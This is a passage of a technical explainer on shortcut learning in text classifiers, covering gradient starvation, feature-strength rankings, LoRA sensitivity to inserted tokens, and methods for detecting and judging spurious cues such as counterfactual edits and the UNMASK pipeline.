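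Under cross-entropy loss, a feature the model learns quickly slows its learning of other features that predict the same label. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the gradient from that example scales with $1-p$. When the faster feature raises $p$ from about 0.5 at the start of training to 0.99, the gradient falls to about a fiftieth of its initial size. The slower feature occurs in the same examples, so its gradient shrinks too, even though the model has barely begun to learn it.

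A linear model with two perfectly predictive features shows the effect exactly. Let the features be $ay$ and $by$, where $a$ and $b$ are their scales. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = a\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = b\,(1-p)$$

Both weight updates contain the factor $1-p$, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio $a:b$ throughout training. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its scale, so the contributions stay in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. A feature with three times the scale of the other supplies 90% of the score, and the prediction always follows it when the two disagree on a new example.

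A network with hidden layers can fail to use the slower-to-learn feature at all. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on each of two arrangements of points in a plane, which differed by a slight shift. The network used only the horizontal position when a straight line could separate the classes, but used both coordinates when no straight line could. In the separable case, it still did not use the second coordinate after longer training, or with weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

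### What the model represents before training

How easily a network learns a feature also depends on the network's state before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of untrained image networks. Colour was the easiest property to read from these activations, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured property became harder to read than before training.

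Hermann and Lampinen also tested an easy feature against a more accurate hard one, using strings of 32 bits as inputs. The network could extract the easy feature with a single linear layer, but the hard one required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90% of the time. In the training set of 256 examples, the easy feature had about 51 exceptions and the hard one about 26, so the network did not prefer the feature with fewer exceptions.

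Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained model to predict, with little computation, which features it will use once trained. In fine-tuning, the equivalent starting point is the pretrained model, whose activations already contain a lot of information about the text.

All of these experiments use features that the researchers designed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. It is hard to count the linear pieces needed to recognise sarcasm, for example. For text, researchers have instead trained models on data where several features predict the label and recorded which one the model relies on.

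Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this preference with a set of tasks called MSGS. They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, which gave 20 tasks where both features predict the label in training. The grammatical features include verb forms, parts of speech and sentence structure. The surface features require no grammar and concern the words "the" and "a", the position of a word, the number of words, or capital letters. Nine control tasks, one for each feature, test whether a model can learn that feature when no other feature predicts the label. Warstadt and colleagues also dropped several grammatical features that their models didn't encode, so a model's use of the surface feature reflects a preference and not just a failure to encode the grammatical one.

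RoBERTa came to prefer the grammatical features only after far more pretraining than it needed to represent them. A model can therefore represent the information needed for the intended rule and still use other features, which may help explain why BERT relied on the opening article in Han and Tsvetkov's "-ing" task.

### A ranking of 37 text features

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extended such contests to 37 features of ordinary text. Some are stylistic, such as formality, hedging or whether the text is in Spanish or English. Others concern content, such as whether a passage contains a false claim or harmful advice. Nine are mechanical marks, including a planted word, a fixed opening sentence and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

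Each contest uses two of the four cells in a grid for training and the other two for testing. For the example of code and Spanish, the grid looks like this:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, label X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, label Y |

Suppose researchers train a classifier to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. If it then answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, it has learned the language, and if it gives the opposite answers, it has learned to recognise code. A language model wrote the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and a second model checked the features of each passage. The researchers could build 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used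 Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with a prompt that asked for X or Y without explaining the letters.

For features $A$ and $B$, the outcome is the average log-odds, over the two test cells, of the label that $A$ implies against the label that $B$ implies. The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength $s$, chosen so that differences in strength match the outcomes as closely as possible:

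$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

The strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. A gap of 2.3 in strength means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. To test this, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted which feature would win the missing pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with full fine-tuning and 96.5% with linear probes. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ also beat $C$ in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

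Features that affect the whole passage, such as leetspeak and the language it is written in, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Exaggerating a weak feature strengthened it only a little. In one test, every sentence of an unemotional passage was an outrageous falsehood, including a claim that underground clockwork drives the tides. The classifier still favored the label that matched the passage's tone, by odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on examples where the lies also differ in tone will therefore probably learn to detect tone instead.

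The fixed opening sentence, "For general reference.", is the closest match to TextLen's prefix. It is one of the mechanical marks, which as a group were much stronger cues in fine-tuning than their effect on the model's activations would suggest. For probes, the effect on activations predicts well which cue is preferred, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

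For the main probe in these experiments, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a passage. Let $u$ be the difference between the average activations for the two values of feature $A$, and $v$ the same for feature $B$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the values of the features in a given cell, each 1 or −1, and suppose that their effects simply add up. The average activation in that cell is then:

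$$h(a,b) = h_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a\,u + b\,v)$$

The training cells are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their averages differ by $u+v$. A strongly regularised probe points roughly in this direction and places its boundary at the midpoint, $h_0$. In the test cell (1, −1), where the features disagree, the average score is:

$$(u+v)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(u-v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right)$$

The two terms containing $u \cdot v$ cancel, so the angle between the vectors doesn't matter. A positive score means the probe gives the label that $A$ implies, which happens whenever $u$ is longer than $v$. If switching the language moves the activations by 3 units and switching between code and prose moves them by 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of language. In the other test cell, the score has the same size and the opposite sign, and the probe again gives the label that the language implies.

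The score is the difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature, which is the form required for Elo-like ratings. A feature's strength is half the squared length of its activation difference. The same squares appeared in the linear model of gradient starvation. Real probes match this only approximately, because features don't add up perfectly and averaging over tokens discards word order.

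Averaging activations over a long passage also dilutes the effect of a single word. A fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that word wherever it occurs, which may be why inserted marks do so much better in fine-tuning. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Activation differences averaged over the passage have a rank correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuning strength (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation is 0.85 when the differences are measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

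### How far the ranking holds

The order of the features changes little from one model to another. When the researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with two larger Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on 100 pairs, rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, but most remained weak.

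A single strength score per feature doesn't fully predict which feature a model will follow. When trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, the model followed mood. When the researchers made the confident passages sad and the hedged ones happy, it followed confidence. Such reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning, and the researchers could not explain them. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. Probes and fine-tuning agreed only partially with two correlated features, and they agreed even less in a test with six. This is an important gap because real datasets often contain more than two cues.

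This ranking of cues also holds when the training data contains no counterexamples. Adding counterexamples, or naming the intended feature in the prompt, can change which cue the model prefers. Models trained to generate text tend to have the same preferences.

AI agents carried out most of the experiments in the write-up, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. The greatest concern is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. If the model that wrote them made lies subtle and formality obvious, for example, the ranking would partly reflect how that model writes. This problem is less likely to affect the main result than the rank of any one feature, since the ratings predicted the results for held-out pairs.

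### Stray tokens and LoRA

Real artifacts seldom mark every example of a class. Web text, for example, may contain leftover HTML tags or dates that happen to be more common under one label. *LoRA Users Beware*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports experiments that imitate such artifacts. Co-author Mateos Salles describes the same experiments in a thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026), and adds an informal theory.

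The researchers inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into examples of one class and left the other classes unchanged. They varied the share of examples in that class with insertions from 0% to 100%, and inserted either one token or enough to equal 5% or 10% of the text. The main models came from the Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3 families and had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these models with LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 on film reviews (IMDB), financial news, questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and short biographies.

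A single token determined almost all of the model's predictions. When every training review of one class contained a date, the fine-tuned model assigned that class to about 98% of 25,000 test reviews that all contained a date, regardless of their opinion of the film. The result was similar whichever class had the dates in training. A model trained without the dates split the same reviews 56% to 44%. An ideal learner would also have followed the date, because it predicted the training labels perfectly and the wording of a review does not.

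The researchers measured reliance on the tokens more generally by subtracting a model's accuracy on clean test data from its accuracy on test data with the tokens inserted as in training. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a Snowflake model with 335 million parameters, trained on film reviews with tokens in half the examples of one class.

| Inserted tokens | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
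|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of the text | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names, 10% of the text | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the text | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

The date's position made almost no difference. With one date and a rank of 1, the gap was 4.14 points when the date came first, 4.21 when it came last and 4.24 when its position was random. The exact token didn't matter much either. Different reviews usually contained different dates, so the model learned to respond to dates in general.

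Mateos Salles concludes that a higher rank increases reliance on sparse tokens and reduces reliance on dense ones. Mateos Salles suggests this happens because an inserted token shifts the model's activations in one consistent direction, which even a rank-1 update can capture, while the meaning of a review needs several directions. On this explanation, extra rank mostly strengthens the shortcut when tokens are sparse, but lets the update capture the review's meaning as well when they are dense. The explanation isn't presented as proven, and single dates don't follow the pattern, since their gap shrinks slightly as the rank rises.

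The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because it depends on how many mistakes the model makes without the token. If half the reviews in one class contain the token, following it can correct at most half of that class's errors. The gap is averaged over two classes, so it can't exceed a quarter of that class's error rate. If a model misclassifies only 4% of the class without the token, its gap can be at most one point, even if it follows the token every time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had gaps of 0.81 to 0.95 points on film reviews with dense tokens, but gaps this small don't show that it ignored the tokens.

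On CommonSenseQA, which has five possible answers, the same arithmetic gives a maximum of about 10 points. The smallest model reached this maximum at three of the four ranks, so it almost never gave the marked answer unless the token was there. It had probably learned very little about the questions, so it had little besides the token to base its answers on.

Training time accounts for much of the apparent benefit of a high rank. With dense tokens in film reviews, the smallest model's gap after 500 training steps was 20.14 points at rank 1 and 6.97 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gaps were 5.27 and 4.34. The rank-1 model may have needed more training to learn what the reviews meant.

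Neither a larger model nor full fine-tuning removed the effect. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points with dense dates. Under full fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model had a gap of 14.79 points on film reviews, compared with 1.19 to 8.64 under LoRA. An engineer who finds stray tokens in one class therefore can't rely on a particular LoRA rank or on full fine-tuning to keep the model from using them.

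## Listing the suspect cues and testing whether the model uses them

In TextLen, Han and Tsvetkov added the cue themselves, so they knew what to test for. An engineer working with real data has to find the cues first. The work has four steps:

1. List candidate cues.
2. Check which of them correlate with the label in the training data.
3. Check which of those the trained model relies on.
4. Decide whether that reliance is wrong.

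The third step needs its own test because a model may not use a correlation in its training data. The fourth step takes judgement because some cues, such as negation words, also affect the correct answer.

### Accuracy by group

If the engineer suspects a particular cue, the simplest check is to divide the test set into groups and compare accuracy across them. Much lower accuracy in the minority groups suggests a shortcut, but these groups are often too small to give a reliable accuracy estimate.

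For example, *UNMASK* gives accuracy on MultiNLI's development set for the six groups that Sagawa and colleagues defined. BERT did worst on neutral examples with a negation word, of which there are only 87. After ordinary fine-tuning (ERM), it got 62.07% of them right, or 54 examples, on average over three training runs. The standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{87}} \approx 0.052$$

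A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 points either way, from 52% to 72%. The spread of 4.14 points reported in the paper is the standard deviation across three runs on the same 87 examples, so it leaves out sampling error. Each example is worth 1.15 points, and RoBERTa scored 77.01% under three different remedies because it averaged 67 correct answers with each. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 examples.

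When two models are tested on the same examples, it is more informative to count the examples that only one of them gets right. Suppose a new model corrects 12 of the old model's mistakes in this group and makes 4 new ones. Accuracy rises by nine points, but 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If 16 groups all had a true accuracy of 80% and each measurement had a standard error of two points, the lowest measurement would average about 76.5%. Choosing the worst group on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this bias.

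A minority group may be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue, even with plenty of examples. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned two models on MultiNLI and tested them on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. One set came from HANS, and the other came from MultiNLI's development set, limited to pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

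| Model | Non-entailed pairs from HANS | Non-entailed pairs from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Both sets test the same cue, but results on them suggest very different conclusions about RoBERTa. The HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". Some errors on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap shortcut.

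Rankings of remedies by worst-group accuracy don't always carry over to other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best remedy on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy on the groups that matter in the planned use, even when published results look good.

### Changing only the cue

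Comparing groups means comparing different texts. With a counterfactual edit, the engineer instead changes the cue in a text without changing its correct label, then compares the model's predictions before and after. Any difference in the predictions must come from the edit.

TextLen allows an almost perfect edit. Replacing "Negative." with "Positive." at the front of a sentence leaves the rest of the text and its length unchanged, since both prefixes are one word long. Deleting the prefix would be a worse test because it would shorten the text by a word, which changes the core attribute slightly, and because BERT never saw a sentence without a prefix during fine-tuning.

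The formula for the best rule on TextLen's training data shows what the swap should do to a model that has learned this rule. At a majority fraction of 90%, changing the prefix from "Negative." to "Positive." always adds 2 ln 9, or about 4.4 units, to the log-odds of "long". The effect on the probability depends on the length of the text:

| Words in the text | Probability of "long" after "Negative." | Probability of "long" after "Positive." | Does the answer change? |
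|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.7% | No |
| 18 | 3% | 72% | Yes |
| 22 | 28% | 97% | Yes |
| 30 | 98.3% | 99.98% | No |

The model relies on the prefix equally in all four rows, but the answer changes only when the text's length leaves the answer uncertain. An engineer who tried the swap on a few very short or very long texts would wrongly conclude that the prefix has no effect. It is better to test many texts and record the change in log-odds or probability as well as the number of changed answers.

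Across all of TextLen, the swap would change this model's answer on about 34% of texts, which matches the gap between its accuracy on majority groups (98%) and minority groups (64%). The two methods agree because the prefixes were assigned at random within each class, so groups in the same class differ only in prefix. Natural groups differ in many ways, so for them swapping the cue gives better evidence that the cue itself is responsible for the gap.

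Like Han and Tsvetkov's comparison of training influence, the swap works only for a cue that someone has already named.

### Searching for suspicious words

The simplest search for unknown cues counts how often each word occurs with each label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more common a label is among examples with the word than in the data overall. PMI alone exaggerates the link between rare words and labels, since a word that occurs once always appears with just one label, so researchers usually add a minimum count or a similar correction.

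Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this correction with a statistical test. For a word that occurs $n$ times, let $\hat{p}$ be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word were uninformative. SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0$ is one third. The test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

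Suppose one word occurs 100 times, 45% of them in contradictions, and another occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions. PMI ranks the first word higher, but its $z$ is 2.5, compared with 5.7 for the second. Because SNLI has about 28,000 different words, Gardner and colleagues avoided chance findings by using a strict threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5, which only the second word passes. In the real data, the test flagged many more words than PMI had, including "to" and "for", which were the most strongly linked to the neutral label.

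To see whether models learned these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned ALBERT model one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the first group by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. They acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural, so a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

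The test also becomes less selective as a dataset grows. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a writer who starts with two equally likely labels but discards a share $r$ of the examples that pair a particular word with one of them. Among the remaining examples with that word, the other label's share is $1/(2-r)$. If $r$ is 10%, that share is 52.6%, which most people would never notice, but the word reaches a $z$ of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. In a large enough dataset, almost every common word will fail the test, so the test does little to identify which words do any harm.

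Another way to find suspect cues is to look for words whose meaning inside the model changes during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones and "book" only in positive ones, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. The words whose internal representations were most similar to that of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

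Chew and colleagues turned this into a score, the average change in predicted sentiment when a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before fine-tuning are replaced by those from after it. "Movie" scored 67.4 and "film", which had no artificial link to the label, scored 0.03. When RoBERTa was trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored only 0.09. But the sentiment predictions come from a reference model trained on unfiltered data, and an engineer who has such data already knows a good deal about the cue.

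### Patterns proposed by a language model

Searches over single words can't find a cue such as word overlap, which depends on two texts at once. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describes a pipeline that has a language model propose more complex patterns and then tests them. Its main experiment used 5,000 MultiNLI examples with equal numbers of each label.

The pipeline first shows GPT-4o small batches of examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of texts. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code's output on the examples and sends faulty code back for correction. This stage began with 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and code that didn't work.

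The pipeline then checks whether each pattern correlates with a label. It counts how often each pattern occurs with each label and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, about 26 of the 516 tests would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the pipeline applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It also requires the correlation to reappear in the 30% of examples it had set aside.

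A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent. For example, 83% of the pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis are contradictions, which gives odds of about 5 to 1. Without the pattern, the odds are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10. The pipeline ranks the remaining patterns by a score that combines the odds ratio, how often the pattern occurs and how well it predicts the label, and keeps the top ten.

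The last two stages test the model. The first is a quick screening on examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. If the model predicts the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the final stage. All ten patterns passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.

Finally, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than three points and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

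The table shows the results. The change is in BERT's probability of the associated label, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
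| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
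| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both texts, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

Nine of the ten patterns affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. Some of the patterns are related, since three measure word overlap, six involve negation or other absolute words, and one measures length. Both models learned from the same dataset, so analyzing the data alone could not have shown that RoBERTa was less sensitive to some of the patterns.

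The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. *UNMASK* cites this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will exploit it. The principle is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. BERT's average change was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 for negation words, and the test had only 27 pairs. The paper puts the test's statistical power at 0.34, so the test would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times out of three. Detecting such an effect four times out of five at the 1% level would take about 120 pairs. Whether BERT relies on the pattern, which occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, remains open.

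The sentiment results are clearer. In each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the pipeline found ten patterns, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average changes were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. *UNMASK* explains that such words express the sentiment the model should detect.

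These results show that BERT doesn't need the removed words, though it may still use them when they are present. To keep a review positive after removing "excellent", GPT-4o has to express the praise another way, and BERT can use the new wording instead. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

### What the edits can miss

In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. The errors were mostly small changes of meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely". Even a correct edit usually changes more than the cue. In one published example, the original hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows this style of construction. GPT-4o changed it to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". It also rewrote part of the premise, and the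 edit removed four patterns at once.

The edit still contradicts the premise and still uses negation. It passes the automatic check because the pattern's word list contains "no" and "can't" but not "cannot". A drop in the probability of contradiction would therefore show that BERT relies on certain negation words, not that it over-relies on negation in general.

The edits also remove several patterns together when a text contains more than one, so the measured change is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. The three word-overlap patterns had some of the largest changes in the table, but part of that may come from the amount of rewriting, since leaving only two shared words can mean rewriting most of a sentence. A second set of edits that rewrote as much text but kept the overlap would show how much of the change comes from the rewriting.

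The patterns also depend on the model that proposes them. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o in the discovery stages, it proposed nine of the original ten patterns, and eight of its top ten matched GPT-4o's. On CivilComments, the original pipeline recovered six of the eight identities without seeing any identity labels, but missed male and female. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and matched none of the identities.

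Some cues cannot be written as simple code. *UNMASK* lists topic and style among the cues it can't find, and an independent benchmark suggests this is a serious gap.

### Cues of style and subject

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted text cues into three classes: certain words, the style of the writing, and the concepts discussed. They divided these into seven types and inserted each into existing datasets. In the Yelp restaurant reviews, for instance, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They used one test set with the same pattern and another with it reversed, so a model that ignores the cue should score the same on both.

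The table shows how many points macro F1 drops from the normal to the reversed test set for three of the models. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy, out of 100 here, that gives each class equal weight. The first five rows come from a task with four emotions and the last two from ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth.

| Type of cue | What varied with the label | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
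|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Synonyms | One of 15 phrases like "honestly" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Category | A country or a city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Register | Formal or casual style | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Author | The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Concept | A passage about aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of another concept | Praise or criticism of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

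BERT relied on every type of cue. The test sets used country and city names that hadn't appeared in training, so it had even learned the general difference between countries and cities. That cue barely affected the Llama models, but style cues still lowered their scores by more than 30 points. Occurrence cues are the easiest to find by counting words, so the searches described above work best on some of the cues least likely to affect larger models.

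The pattern was less consistent on Yelp. Style lowered Llama 2 7B's score by only 3 to 5 points there, while the word "honestly" lowered the larger Llama 2 13B's score by 56.2 points. These experiments therefore don't support a firm ranking of which cues are most dangerous. The style tests also depend on reviews rewritten by another language model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed the correct rating of some lukewarm reviews.

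Zhou and colleagues inspected individual predictions with SHAP, a method that assigns each word of the input a share of the prediction. In 100 Yelp reviews, "honestly" contributed an average of 1.58 towards BERT's five-star rating and −0.85 towards its one-star rating. Other words averaged about zero, partly because positive and negative words cancel out. An engineer can use these scores to spot a suspicious word without editing anything, but a cue such as formality is harder to see because its contribution is spread across many words.

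To test for style, the engineer can adapt the prefix swap by having a language model rewrite the same texts in two registers, then comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions on each version. The hard part is thinking of which styles to test, and it helps to ask how each class of text reached the dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the example of professional critics, who write more formally than ordinary reviewers and also give lower ratings.

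### When reliance on a cue is wrong

Once the tests show that a model relies on a cue, the engineer has to decide whether it should. Researchers disagree about this decision because they define spurious correlations differently.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = p(y) = \frac{1}{K}$$

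Here $x_i$ is a simple feature, such as the presence of a word, and $K$ is the number of labels. They argue that complex language tasks should meet this condition, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how to understand them.

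They accept that the correlation helps someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. If "amazing" will be just as common in next year's positive reviews, giving it some weight improves a review filter. The condition therefore suits a researcher testing language understanding better than an engineer building a working filter.

Joshi and colleagues object that the strict definition treats two kinds of cue alike. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a review doesn't change the sentiment, so the name is irrelevant. But removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" changes whether the sentence contradicts its premise. A model has to use that word but must not rely on it alone.

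They express the difference with two probabilities, borrowed from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the correct label changes when something else replaces the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label produces the label in question:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{without}} \ne y \mid \text{feature present},\, Y = y\big)$$

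$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{with}} = y \mid \text{feature absent},\, Y \ne y\big)$$

$Y_{\text{without}}$ and $Y_{\text{with}}$ are the correct labels after the change, and both probabilities are averages over the texts in which the feature might occur. A cue is irrelevant if its PN and PS are both low, and necessary but not sufficient if its PN is high and its PS is low. TextLen's prefix has a PN and a PS of zero, because no swap changes the length. According to Joshi and colleagues, negation, word overlap and most of the other cues that researchers have studied in text have a high PN.

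Computing these probabilities exactly would require correct labels for many altered texts, which would be laborious to collect. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell whether the probabilities are high or low. The judgment still depends on context, because a film's title is usually irrelevant to the sentiment of a review but becomes relevant in a sentence that compares another film to "Titanic".

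The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In an artificial task from the same paper, the label depends on whether the first two symbols of a sequence match, and including the symbol 2 reverses the label. If matching and non-matching sequences are equally common, the 2 alone does not predict the label, as Gardner and colleagues require. Yet it is necessary, because adding or removing it always changes the correct label. Gardner and colleagues' requirement concerns how often a feature occurs with each label, while necessity concerns what happens to the label when the feature changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) draws a similar distinction, and Joshi and colleagues cite its toy example, in which neither property implies the other.

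When a necessary word predicts the label, Gardner and colleagues regard the correlation as a fault in the data, whereas Joshi and colleagues hold that it can simply reflect the word's effect on the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues' account is more useful for judging a trained model because it determines which test to apply.

The counterfactual edit is enough to test an irrelevant cue. The correct label stays the same, so a consistent change in the prediction is a mistake. Removing a necessary cue should often change the prediction, so a change isn't evidence of a shortcut. The engineer instead needs examples that contain the cue but have different labels, to see whether the model gives the same answer every time. HANS does this for word overlap. The weakness of such tests is that something other than the cue must differ between the examples, which is why HANS and MultiNLI gave such different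 results for the same model.

*UNMASK* partly avoids this problem by rephrasing the text to remove negation words while keeping their meaning. But its list of exploited patterns for CivilComments includes derogatory terms such as "idiot", which had the largest effect. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "excellent" is part of what makes a review positive. The test therefore shows that BERT responds strongly to these words, but doesn't establish that it is wrong to do so.

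*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several more definitions of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that researchers often judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task or conflicts with a wider goal like fairness, instead of applying a formal definition. An engineer can make these judgments explicit by writing down, for each cue, whether its link to the label should hold once the model is deployed and who would be harmed if it didn't.

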